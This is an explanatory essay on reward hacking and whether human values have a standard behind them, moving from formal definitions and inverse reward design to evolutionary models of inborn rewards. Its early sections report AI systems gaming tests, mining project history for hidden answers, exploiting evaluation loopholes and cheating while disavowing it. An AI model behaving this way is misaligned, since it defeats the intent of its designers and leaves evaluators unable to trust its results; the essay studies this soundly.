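# Whether anything stands behind human values as a designer's intent stands behind a reward function

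## What does a designer's intent do when a system hacks its reward?

Reward hacking is a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores well on the measure its designers gave it, but in a way that defeats what they wanted. It counts as a failure because of what the designers meant by the measure. Human values are what people care about for its own sake, as shown by their wants, choices and judgments. Philosophers have long asked whether those values could themselves be mistaken. Reward hacking raises a new form of that question, which is whether anything stands behind human values as a designer's intent stands behind a measure. The answer depends on exactly what intent contributes in the AI case, which is easier to describe than the human one.

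### Reward functions and how systems hack them

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, through a method called reinforcement learning. A *reward function* scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns points for putting a mug in the sink and loses points for breaking it. The *intended objective* behind the reward function is what the designers wanted the system to achieve, such as a clean house. The two tend to differ because a computer has to be able to calculate the reward function, and nobody knows how to calculate "a clean house".

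A collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, drawn from the work of more than a hundred researchers, includes one about NetHack, a dungeon-crawling computer game from 1987. In 2024 a team trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed at this, and the new agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts. But the researchers found that it stayed on the first level, where it hunted a monster called the yellow mold and ate it. Eating yellow mold makes the player's character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance, and eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The agent received its reward because the reward function checked only whether an Oracle symbol stood next to it.

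Language models that write software show the same pattern, with tests in the role of the reward function. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes tasks that each come with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. A function for recognising palindromes, for instance, should ignore case and punctuation, yet one test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A model can pass every test only by breaking the specification. Models seem prone to cheating on hard problems. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built an environment from which the answers could not leak, and found that nearly every model still tried to recover them from the project's history, its store of past versions or stray files elsewhere on the machine. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), however, rates range from zero for two Claude models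 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### A definition and a theorem

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A *policy* is a complete rule for how to act in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the written reward function, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the intended objective, which the definition treats as a second reward function. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of available policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

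J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The written reward ranks policy π′ above π, but the intended objective ranks π above π′. If the set of policies contains no two that are ranked in opposite orders like this, the pair of reward and objective is unhackable.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a higher score the less clutter a camera detects. The robot can tidy the room, do nothing, or throw a cloth over the camera. Covering the camera earns the highest score, because the camera then detects no clutter, whereas tidying leaves a few things in view.

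| What the robot does | Score | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies the room | 8 | 8 |
| Idles | 0 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 10 | 0 |

Covering the camera scores higher than tidying (10 to 8) but is worth less (0 to 8), so the score and the worth form a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A robot that never finds the cloth, for example, will tidy.

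The paper's main theorem mostly rules out a reward function that omits some of what the designers want yet never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they put its policies in the same order. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial on that set are either equivalent on it or hackable. (A set of policies is open, roughly, if one can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, and still have a policy in the set.) The set of all stationary policies, those whose choices depend only on the present state, meets this condition. So does the set of policies that come close to the best available score, and so does the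 set of policies that act almost without randomness.

The reason is easiest to see for policies that may toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If a pair of rewards is unhackable and non-trivial, some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. A biased coin can choose between these two policies, and both expected rewards rise as the best policy becomes more likely. Any other policy matches one of these mixtures on the first reward and one on the second. If those were different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So every policy matches the same mixture on both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The proof for stationary policies needs more machinery, but it also rests on the fact that expected reward is linear in how often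 a policy takes each action in each state.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. If a finite set contains at least two policies that differ in those visit counts, then for every reward function there is another, non-trivial one that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. One of the paper's practical suggestions is therefore to limit what the system can do. If the cleaning robot has no cloth and can only tidy or idle, the two columns agree.

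The definition's most relevant feature here is its symmetry, which the paper that introduced it calls counter-intuitive. If J₁ and J₂ form a hackable pair, they still do when swapped. The inequalities show that two rankings disagree, but not which one is the written reward and which is what somebody actually wanted. That label comes from outside the mathematics. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive, and asks for one that picks out reasonable stand-ins for the true reward and sets a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. This may well be an improvement, but it still requires someone to designate one reward as the true one.

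### Deleting the column

Without the right-hand column, the table describes only a robot with three things it can do, worth 8, 0 and 10 points. Covering the camera earns the most, so a robot that covers the camera is doing well. It isn't cheating just because few robots do it, the engineers were surprised, or the room is still full of socks. An excellent chess move can also be rare and surprising and leave the board in a mess. Studying the robot more closely wouldn't show that it was cheating either, since the same robot with the same cloth would be doing exactly what it should if its owner had wanted the camera covered, perhaps because guests were staying.

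Something close to this deletion happened in June 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over a hundred coding tasks to estimate how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run that exploits a loophole as a failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that other ways of handling the same runs give estimates above 270 hours. METR trusts none of these figures. They differ by a factor of more than twenty, even though the model's behaviour is the same in each case, because each way of scoring the runs depends on a different view of what the tasks were for.

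A reader who still feels that covering the camera must be cheating has probably inferred the designer's intent from the scoring rule. Nobody sets up a camera to detect clutter hoping that a robot will cover it, so the rule is a strong hint about what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this kind of inference into an algorithm. It compares the designer to a speaker. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually means that not all of them are, although the words do not entail it, and a listener works this out by considering what else the speaker could have said. Similarly, a robot can treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

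Their example is an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function with dirt, grass and targets in mind, and then the robot meets lava. Her reward function gives no sensible score for lava, and a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. To do better, the robot assumes that Alice was likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her own lights, in the training environment. In symbols, let *w* be the weights that the intended objective puts on features of the world (grass crossed, lava crossed and so on), *v* the weights in the written reward, *M* the training environment, and φ(*v*) the average features of the robot's behaviour when it pursues *v* in *M*. Then

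P(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ(*v*)).

The product *w* · φ(*v*) is the intended value of the behaviour that *v* brings about, and β expresses how good the designer is at her job. With β at zero she might write anything, and with β very large she writes only what works best. Bayes' rule then runs the inference backwards, from the reward on the page to the one in her head:

P(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w* · φ(*v*)) / Z(*w*).

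Here P(*w*) is how plausible *w* was beforehand, and Z(*w*) adds up exp(β *w* · φ(*v*′)) over every reward function *v*′ that she might have written. Since the training map had no lava, Alice would have written the same reward whatever she thought about lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence of her view of lava, and the robot remains uncertain about it. A planner that guards against the worst plausible case drives round the lava. In simulations on maps that were 5% lava, robots that reasoned this way ran into it less often than robots that took the reward literally. A drawback is that such a robot will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

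The cleaning robot could reason likewise. If the owner tested it in a room with nothing to throw over the camera, the score gives it no information about whether covering the camera is acceptable, and a prudent robot would leave the camera alone or ask. But both formulas assume from the start that there is a true reward, *w*. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes outright that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". Inverse reward design can estimate an intention that exists. If no one intended anything, the second formula would still assign probabilities to possible intentions, even though none of them would be correct.

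### Vague intentions and late ones

An obvious objection is that designers' intentions are usually too vague to serve as a second standard alongside the reward function. Designers often learn what they wanted by seeing what the system does.

Designers' intentions can be vague, and some researchers build this into their tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) presents agents with games whose prompts tell them to follow the rules but leave open how they may use the surrounding files, some of which contain solutions. The paper calls the result a grey area. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat a designer as uncertain which formal specification expresses her own preferences, though they generously assume that she could write it down given enough time. Still, a vague intention leaves only some cases undecided. The yellow mold case was clear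 to the NetHack team. A less clear case, from Dharna and colleagues' collection, involves researchers who wanted a humanoid robot to find as many different gaits as possible. They removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, to see what would happen. The robot fell over and slid along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground, which they had thought impossible. They had asked for variety and got it, so perhaps there is no fact of the matter about whether this was a hack. If so, that is because their intention did not settle it, which means that even the unclear case depends on intent.

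Objections that designers raise only after seeing the behaviour are more troublesome. A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. In work published in 2022, a learned controller kept a tokamak's plasma stable for two seconds, which astonished the physicists who ran the machine. It did so partly with coils that were there for another purpose. This put the structure under mechanical strain, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again. No one had written "do not break the reactor" into the reward function, and possibly no one had thought it. But the physicists' concern for the reactor was years older than their objection. Surprise alone would not have led them to object. When the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in 2016, where convention allowed that kind of move only on the third or fourth, experts were just as astonished, but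 nobody called it a hack, because the designers wanted the program to win at Go.

A designer may sometimes make up her mind only on the spot. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate the usual cycle in which designers write a reward, watch the result and edit. Their method collects preferences between pairs of behaviours, typically one from the system trained on the written reward and one from a reference policy, and uses them to learn a correction that is added to the written reward. They describe the designer's true objective as unobservable but assume that it exists all along. In their experiments it did, because a statistical model supplied the preferences. If a person's preference took shape while she watched, the method would work in the same way, but it would fit the reward to a new wish instead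 of recovering an old one. The earlier behaviour would then be unwelcome, but it would be unfair to call it a hack. So the objection does show that a verdict of hacking needs an intention, or at least a settled concern, that was in place before the system acted.

### Definite content, independence and authority

The deleted column supplied *definite content*, meaning that there is a fact about what the owner's intention requires, even in new situations. The owner of the cleaning robot never thought about it hiding a mess with a cloth or turning the camera to face the wall, but both plainly go against what the owner intended.

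The owner's intent is also *independent* of both what the camera scores and what the system takes the intent to be. If the owner intended whatever the camera scored, the two columns would be identical and no robot could hack its reward. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating partly by what a task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models often described what they had done as allowed, perhaps through honest misunderstanding. But a model can misunderstand what a task permits only if that doesn't depend on the model's own interpretation.

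Being definite and independent of the camera is not enough. A downstairs neighbour who hates the noise might give the robot 10 for idling and 0 for everything else. This ranking is definite and independent of the camera. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, it also forms a hackable pair with the score, since the score ranks tidying above idling and the neighbour ranks it below. Yet no one would say that the robot hacks its reward whenever it tidies. The owner's ranking counts because it has a third property, *authority*: the owner set up the score to serve that ranking, so a mismatch gives the owner a reason to rewrite the score. The owner may also have reason to heed the neighbour's complaint, but that complaint is not that the score fails to do what it was set up to do.

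When a system hacks its reward, the mismatch with the designers' intent gives the designers a reason to change the system. It is much less clear whether it gives the system itself a reason to change. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports models that showed awareness that their behaviour went against what users wanted, and that disavowed cheating when asked, but cheated anyway. A table of METR's results in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) shows hacking in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 95% with an added request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Engineers don't need their intent to give the model a reason to change, because they can retrain it regardless. Human values have no such engineer, so for a standard to have authority over them, failing to match it must give the person who holds those values a reason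 to change, which is more than a designer's intent ever had to provide.

A *standard* for human values is whatever those values are supposed to match and could fail to match. It must have definite content, independence and authority, and the sections below test each candidate for all three.

### Where the puzzle comes from

In AI work, human values are usually the standard against which a reward function is judged. Skalse and colleagues consider the hope of giving a system a reward function for some narrow task without risk to people's broader values. They treat the narrow reward as a proxy and the broader values as the true reward, and conclude that the pair will invariably be hackable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold but forgot to exclude his food and his family. His wish fell short of what he wanted.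 Similarly, what a person wants on a given morning may fall short of what that person cares about. In each case, the failure is judged against something more fundamental. But when the question is whether people's deepest values are themselves mistaken, those values can no longer serve as the standard, and it is unclear what could replace them. A claim that humanity is misaligned is incomplete without saying what humanity is misaligned with. Proposed standards include natural selection, human nature, a creator's purposes, a person's own better-informed judgment, and moral facts that nobody made, though it may be that no such standard exists.

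Natural selection is the candidate that looks most like an engineer, since it helped produce the creatures who have the values. Marklund and colleagues observe that people want oxygen and live on a planet that has it because they evolved there, not because anyone adjusted the air to suit them. *Natural selection* is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because they cause the organisms that have them to leave more offspring. An organism's *fitness* is its expected reproductive success, roughly the number of surviving offspring that an organism of its kind tends to leave in its circumstances. Organisms also affect the reproduction of their relatives, who carry many of the same genes. *Inclusive fitness* is an organism's effect on the reproduction of itself and its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. A full sibling has a weight of one half.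 If an animal gives up one offspring and thereby enables a full sister to raise three more, its inclusive fitness rises by one half (three halves minus one), although it has fewer young.

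## Can natural selection be modelled as the designer of human rewards?

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models that treat natural selection as the designer. In these models, fitness represents the intended objective, and what an animal finds rewarding represents the reward function. The models help explain why people care so much about food, company and a pleasant view, and comparatively little about how many descendants they leave.

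### Fitness, inborn rewards and learned values

The comparison involves three levels: fitness, inborn rewards and learned values. Fitness concerns reproduction, and an animal can have high fitness without any idea of it. *Inborn rewards* are what an animal's brain treats as good or bad without learning, such as sweetness or pain. *Learned values* are what the animal seeks or avoids because of experience. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates how much reward is likely to follow each situation, and a situation with a high estimate then works as a reward itself. For example, a dog likes meat from birth but has to learn to like the sound of a tin opener.

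| Trained robot | Animal | The dog |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | Fitness | Puppies |
| Reward function | Inborn rewards | The taste of meat |
| Learned estimates of reward | Learned values | The sound of the tin opener |

It can be hard to tell whether a motive is inborn or learned, but curiosity is probably inborn, even though it helps reproduction only indirectly. This is a problem for the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that everything apart from basic drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain becomes motivating by association with them. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there, and monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth,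 before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. A learned reward also stops being motivating if the thing it predicts no longer follows, whereas exploration doesn't.

Human values, in the sense of what people care about for its own sake, fit neither of the lower two levels, inborn rewards and learned values, perfectly. Inborn rewards are a good candidate because an animal doesn't want them as a means to anything else, whereas a learned value, in the technical sense, is only a forecast of reward. But people care for its own sake about a particular child, a football club or the abolition of slavery, and nobody is born caring about these. Parents care about their child, not about the activity of their own dopamine neurons, where reward signals arise. Human values therefore belong mostly with what people learn, although they are no longer only forecasts of reward, since many supporters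 go on loving a club that has made them miserable for decades.

The models below describe inborn rewards, so they apply to human values only to the extent that inborn rewards shape what people learn to care about. There can be a gap between fitness and inborn rewards, and another between inborn rewards and the values a person ends up with.

### The best reward function for a given fitness

The theory of reinforcement learning works with almost any reward function, whatever its source. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, added a level above it. They start with an agent *A* that learns in some fixed way, a set *R* of reward functions that it might have been born with, and a range of environments that it might have been born into. An agent with reward function *r* learns and acts until the end of its life, which leaves a complete history *h*. A fitness function *F*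 then gives that whole history a number. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness across the environments:

r\* = argmax over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)].

The agent never learns from *F*. It tries only to collect as much *r* as it can, and the definition does not require r\* to resemble *F*.

In the main experiment, a simulated animal lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations change between lives but not within a life. At each step the animal can move, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for one step and adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

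The animal learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Its inborn reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 such functions, gave the animals lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and compared their average fitness. The best function was this one:

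| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the animal is hungry nearly all the time. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04, from −0.01 to −0.05, although the fitness function does not include thirst. Every reward function that led to higher fitness than the best one that ignored thirst had a penalty of this kind, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Reward functions that gave too large a reward for not being thirsty produced animals that drank plenty but ate too little.

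Rewarding exactly what counts as fitness does worse. The simplest reward of that sort gave a positive number for a meal and zero for everything else, and it did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no negative rewards. When each step carries a small negative reward, the actions that an animal has tried come to look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries something new. An animal that gets zero for everything until its first meal has no such incentive to explore.

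A more flexible version could also make hunger unpleasant, but it still left thirst neutral. An animal with that reward benefits from a drink only after it has crossed the grid and eaten. The crossing takes at least five moves, and thirst returns within five moves about four times in ten. The benefit of drinking is therefore delayed and unreliable, which makes it hard to learn from. An inborn dislike of thirst makes drinking rewarding immediately. An animal that cared only about meals would presumably learn to drink too if it had unlimited time to explore, but it has only one lifetime to learn.

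A second experiment produced something like play. Food was now kept in two boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could not gain any fitness in that time. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best still made hunger less unpleasant beside a half-open box (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready when food appeared, whereas animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

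### Happiness as a bonus scheme

In a 2004 draft paper, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker applied the *principal-agent model* to happiness. In the usual example of this model, an owner (the principal) cannot see how hard a manager (the agent) works, and so pays a bonus that depends on profits. Rayo and Becker treat natural selection as a "metaphorical" principal, the person as the agent, and happiness as the bonus.

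The person chooses a level of effort *e*, which leads to output

y = π(e) + z.

Output, y, stands for whatever favoured reproduction among our hunter-gatherer ancestors, such as food, health and the well-being of relatives. The function π gives the expected output for each level of effort, e, and z is luck. Happiness, V(y), has to lie between 0 and 1 because a brain can produce only a limited amount of it. The person maximises expected happiness minus effort, E[V(y)] − e. The principal chooses the function V that leads to the highest expected output.

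If happiness were unlimited, the principal could make every extra berry ecstatic. With a limited range, the steep part of V has to go where it does most good. The person will slack off unless slacking costs enough expected happiness, so the best V makes expected happiness as sensitive as possible to expected output at the effort actually chosen, e\*. Let *g* be the probability density of luck, with a single peak at zero. The sensitivity is then

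∫ V(y) · [−g′(y − π(e\*))] dy.

The term in square brackets is negative below the expected output π(e\*), where the density is rising, and positive above it, where the density is falling. The integral is therefore largest if V is 0 below the expected output and 1 above it. The best happiness function is a step, with complete happiness for doing better than expected and none for doing worse.

Suppose a forager can expect ten pieces of fruit in a day, with her daily haul varying along a bell curve with a standard deviation of two, and her happiness jumps from 0 to 100 when she reaches ten. If she slacks off enough to lose one piece on average, her chance of reaching ten falls from 50% to 31%, so she loses 19 points of expected happiness. She would lose only 5 points if happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 100 for twenty pieces. But if the season improves and she can expect fourteen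 pieces, a jump that stayed at ten would do little to discourage slacking, because she would reach ten 98% of the time with full effort and 93% of the time when slacking. The jump has to move up to fourteen to discourage slacking as much as before.

This is how the model predicts *habituation*, the fading of pleasure in lasting improvements. If today's conditions are yesterday's plus a random change, the best forecast of today's output is yesterday's output, and a person is happy only when doing better than the day before. Other people's results can also improve the forecast. If everyone shares the same weather, a poor harvest is weaker evidence about a person's effort when the neighbours had one too, so the benchmark includes the neighbours' output. With both effects, happiness depends on whether a person's output has risen by more than the neighbours' has. A neighbour's lasting good fortune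 should therefore cause only temporary envy.

Rayo and Becker's published article, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), keeps the moving benchmark but describes happiness as "a measurement tool used to rank alternative actions". Their 2005 draft under the same title explains the mechanism. It drops the cost of effort and assumes instead that a person cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount, and chooses at random among actions that seem about equally good. A steep happiness function makes the differences between actions easier to notice, much as a voltmeter is more precise on the right setting. The step now falls slightly below the best achievable expected output, and approaches it as perception improves. If extreme feelings strain the body, the step becomes an S-shaped curve. The 2004 draft had already suggested that errors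 of judgment could lead to the same function, so the main result doesn't depend on treating effort as a cost.

Rayo and Becker set out to explain habituation and envy, so it is not very surprising that their model predicts both, and it is unclear how much this supports the theory. They also mention other explanations, such as protection from the harm that prolonged strong emotion can do. The fading of envy is a more distinctive prediction, but the 2005 draft argues only that it could help explain surveys in which people report getting used to their own income while still comparing it with other people's.

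A moving benchmark might also lead people to hold back if they realised that success this year would raise the standard for next year. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (2011), Robson and Samuelson model a two-stage choice and find that fitness is highest if people don't foresee how their feelings will adjust. They mention people who expect to be much happier if they move to California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. If the model is right, mistakes like this help people make choices that are good for their fitness. It would also mean that what an animal pursues can differ from what it turns out to enjoy, even if the animal is well adapted.

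### Why not simply want children?

None of this explains why animals have tastes for intermediate things such as food, when a sufficiently clever animal could want only offspring and treat food as a means. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, point out that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that tries each option once, picks whichever gave more offspring and chooses at random if they tie will settle on B a third of the time, while an animal born with a taste for A will always choose A.

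The animal with the taste can expect 5/3 offspring from its choice, and the experimenter 14/9. If these figures held in every generation, the first would have about twice as many descendants as the second after ten generations. Neither the animal with the taste nor any of its ancestors needs to have known why A was better.

Rayo and Robson's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) generalizes this. Fitness depends on an action *x* and an uncertain state of the world, and two signals carry information about that state. The signal *s* represents facts that stayed the same for a very long time, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy. The signal *t* represents local facts, such as where the prey is this morning. The animal observes only *t*, but *s* can still influence what it does because ancestors whose tastes suited *s* left more descendants.

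If the animal knew both signals, it would do best to want offspring alone. If its tastes could depend on every detail of *t*, it could run as an automaton, with a craving for exactly the right action each time. Rayo and Robson regard both as unrealistic. For the remaining case they prove, under some conditions on how the signals and actions affect fitness, that a utility function (a measure of how much the animal wants each outcome) of the following form leads to the best possible choice:

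U = y + α(x, s),

where *y* is offspring and α is a taste for the action itself, over and above any offspring that it brings. Except in special cases, wanting *y* alone does worse.

In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between the action and the ideal action. Imagine an animal deciding how many kilos of fat to put on before winter. The signs it can see suggest 20. Ancestral experience suggests 10, and is three times as precise. The best estimate is three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 20, or 12.5. An animal that wanted only offspring would go by the signs it can see and put on 20. The formula instead gives

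U = y − 3(x − 10)²,

and an animal that maximises this, using only what it can see, puts on exactly 12.5. By its own evidence it is giving up offspring for the sake of a taste for staying near ten kilos. On all the evidence, it has made the best choice available.

A taste is stronger when the ancestral information behind it is more reliable. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. Our ancestors seldom had a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so an inborn fear works well. People often have good reasons to cross a river, so the hiker has to judge each crossing on the spot. Rayo and Robson present this as an anecdote, but it shows how a fear could be out of proportion to the danger and still serve fitness.

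### A gap can be a good design

Humans want sugar, sex and status, while natural selection favours leaving descendants. This gap does not by itself show that humans have gone wrong, because the models predict a gap even when selection has produced the best rewards it could.

The hungry and thirsty animal shows this under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking. One way for it to live is to sit by the water, drink whenever it is thirsty and never eat. Another is to eat one meal in every hundred steps and spend most of the remaining time thirsty. Under the best reward function, the first way loses between one and two points per hundred steps and the second loses about four, so the reward function ranks the first higher. Fitness ranks it lower, since the animal never eats. Fitness and the best reward function are therefore a hackable pair under the definition. Yet of the 3,240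 functions tested, this one led to the most meals, because an animal that learns from it adopts neither way of living and instead learns to go back and forth between the water and the food.

We can find a failure only by looking at what the rewards lead to in a particular environment. If the same animal moved to a grid where thirst no longer prevented eating, it would presumably keep making trips to the water and eat less than it could. Its reward function would then be poor as measured by fitness, although the function itself would not have changed. Rayo and Becker limit their claims to the ancestral environment for this reason, and Rayo and Robson allow that their mechanism may no longer be optimal in a world with contraception.

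### Who wrote down the goal?

In each of these models, a researcher chose the principal's goal. Singh and colleagues decided that a meal would add one to fitness. Their framework accepts any fitness function, so they could have added one for every step spent in the north-east room instead. The same search would then have found the reward function that best kept the animal there, and that goal would have been just as valid mathematically. A computer went through a list of reward functions and the researchers kept the best, so the search wasn't evolution either.

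The designer in the economists' models is a shortcut in the calculation. The 2005 draft explains that giving the principal an objective is just another way of saying that people whose happiness functions led to more output had a reproductive advantage. Robson and Samuelson deny that evolution "literally or deliberately solves a maximization problem". They have in mind a process in which utility functions are heritable, mutation supplies enough variety, and the fitness of each type doesn't depend on how common the other types are. Under those conditions, the population ends up close to what a fitness-maximising designer would have chosen. Whether real selection favours anything so definite is a separate question.

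One can test this by removing the designer. "The principal rewards people for beating expectations" can become "people who were happy when they beat expectations left more descendants" without any loss to the model. Removing the cleaning robot's owner does change the case. If "the owner wanted a tidy room" becomes "robots of this kind sell well", then a robot that covers the camera and sells well has done nothing wrong, because the complaint against it depended on what the owner wanted. The models therefore reproduce the relation between a reward function and an objective, but they don't supply anyone who intended the function to serve the objective.

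More recent work on the origin of biological rewards doesn't find a designer either. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon trace rewards back to their sources. An engineer supplies an AI system's reward, while in homeostatic theories an animal's rewards come from regulating its body. Its temperature, acidity and balance of water and salt must stay within certain limits, and rewards reflect how far the body is from where it needs to be. This is a more concrete account of why thirst is unpleasant than a search through 3,240 functions. But it doesn't explain why the body has those set points, beyond attributing them to evolution.

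Hamidi and Deacon don't think the explanation can stop at natural selection, because evolution has no purposes and can begin only once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They look instead to the physics of self-maintenance. In their minimal model, one chemical process makes catalysts and another builds a container around them, and each keeps the other going. A system like this can succeed or fail at persisting without an engineer to define success. They also doubt that a single number can represent what an animal seeks. An animal needs to keep its body temperature between lethal limits, for example, rather than maximize it.

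This would be a kind of goal without a designer, and perhaps a bacterium that falls apart has failed at something. Hamidi and Deacon say that their minimal notion of agency is not enough for a theory of human agency, and that they haven't shown how such a process could give rise to evolution within a brain. Such a goal also wouldn't put an intention behind human values, so a person who risks death to save a stranger may be doing badly at persisting but hasn't misunderstood what anyone meant.

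## Does natural selection favour anything as definite as an intention?

In a formal model that treats natural selection as a designer, the modeller decides what selection favours, but nobody decides this in nature, so selection might not favour anything definite enough to serve as a standard. A person can want only one of two things that always occur together. If every tidy room in a house is also quiet, the owner can still want the tidiness and not care about the quiet, and this settles what a cleaning robot should do if a tidy room is ever noisy. Natural selection has no mind, so it can't want one thing and ignore the other.

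### The heart that pumps and thumps

Hearts pump blood, and they also make a thumping noise. In an imaginary population where only some animals have hearts, the animals that pump are exactly the ones that thump. Those with hearts leave more offspring, and some generations later every animal has one. Most biologists would say that pumping spread because it helped, and that thumping merely came along with it. In the terms the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced in 1984, there was *selection of* both traits, since both became more common, but *selection for* pumping alone, since only pumping caused the animals to reproduce more.

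Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, denied that a mindless process could favour pumping over thumping. Both are atheists who accept that species descend from common ancestors, so theirs is not a creationist argument. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs it from four premises, which for the heart come to this:

1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened are true. For example, if the two traits had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
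2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

It follows that there was no selection for pumping as opposed to thumping, and the same goes for any two traits that always occur together.

Sober agrees that natural selection is mindless, and that selection for pumping implies something about what would have happened if hearts had done only one of pumping and thumping. But selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, and experiments can separate causes that always occur together in the wild. One could muffle an animal's heart without stopping the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which animals survive. If two genes always occur together, researchers can disable one, then the other, then both,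 and compare how well the animals reproduce. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves recommend this method for finding out whether the whisky or the ice makes people tipsy. The causal difference that the experimenters discover doesn't depend on their minds.

Evolutionary theory also has general results of the kind that, according to the argument, it lacks. Sober's example is a 1930 model of the sex ratio by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. In a simple version, animals mate at random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and some parents have only sons while others have only daughters. If males outnumber females, selection favours having daughters. Suppose that 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the average male has two offspring and the average female has three. A parent of four daughters can then expect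 twelve grandchildren, and a parent of four sons only eight. If there had been 40 males and 60 females, parents of sons would have had the advantage. The model supports this counterfactual claim, which can be true without anyone intending anything.

Fisher's result follows from its assumptions much as a theorem does, so some philosophers would refuse to call it a law of nature. This does not affect Sober's reply, because the argument requires laws only to support claims about what would have happened, and the model supports such claims whether or not its result is a law.

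Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think laws of selection are very unlikely to exist, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the creature and its surroundings. They have heard that more than ten thousand species share Central Park, and a law covering all of them would have to account for each kind of creature and each kind of environment. This is a good reason to doubt that one law covers all adaptation, but not to doubt narrower results like Fisher's, which are enough to answer the argument.

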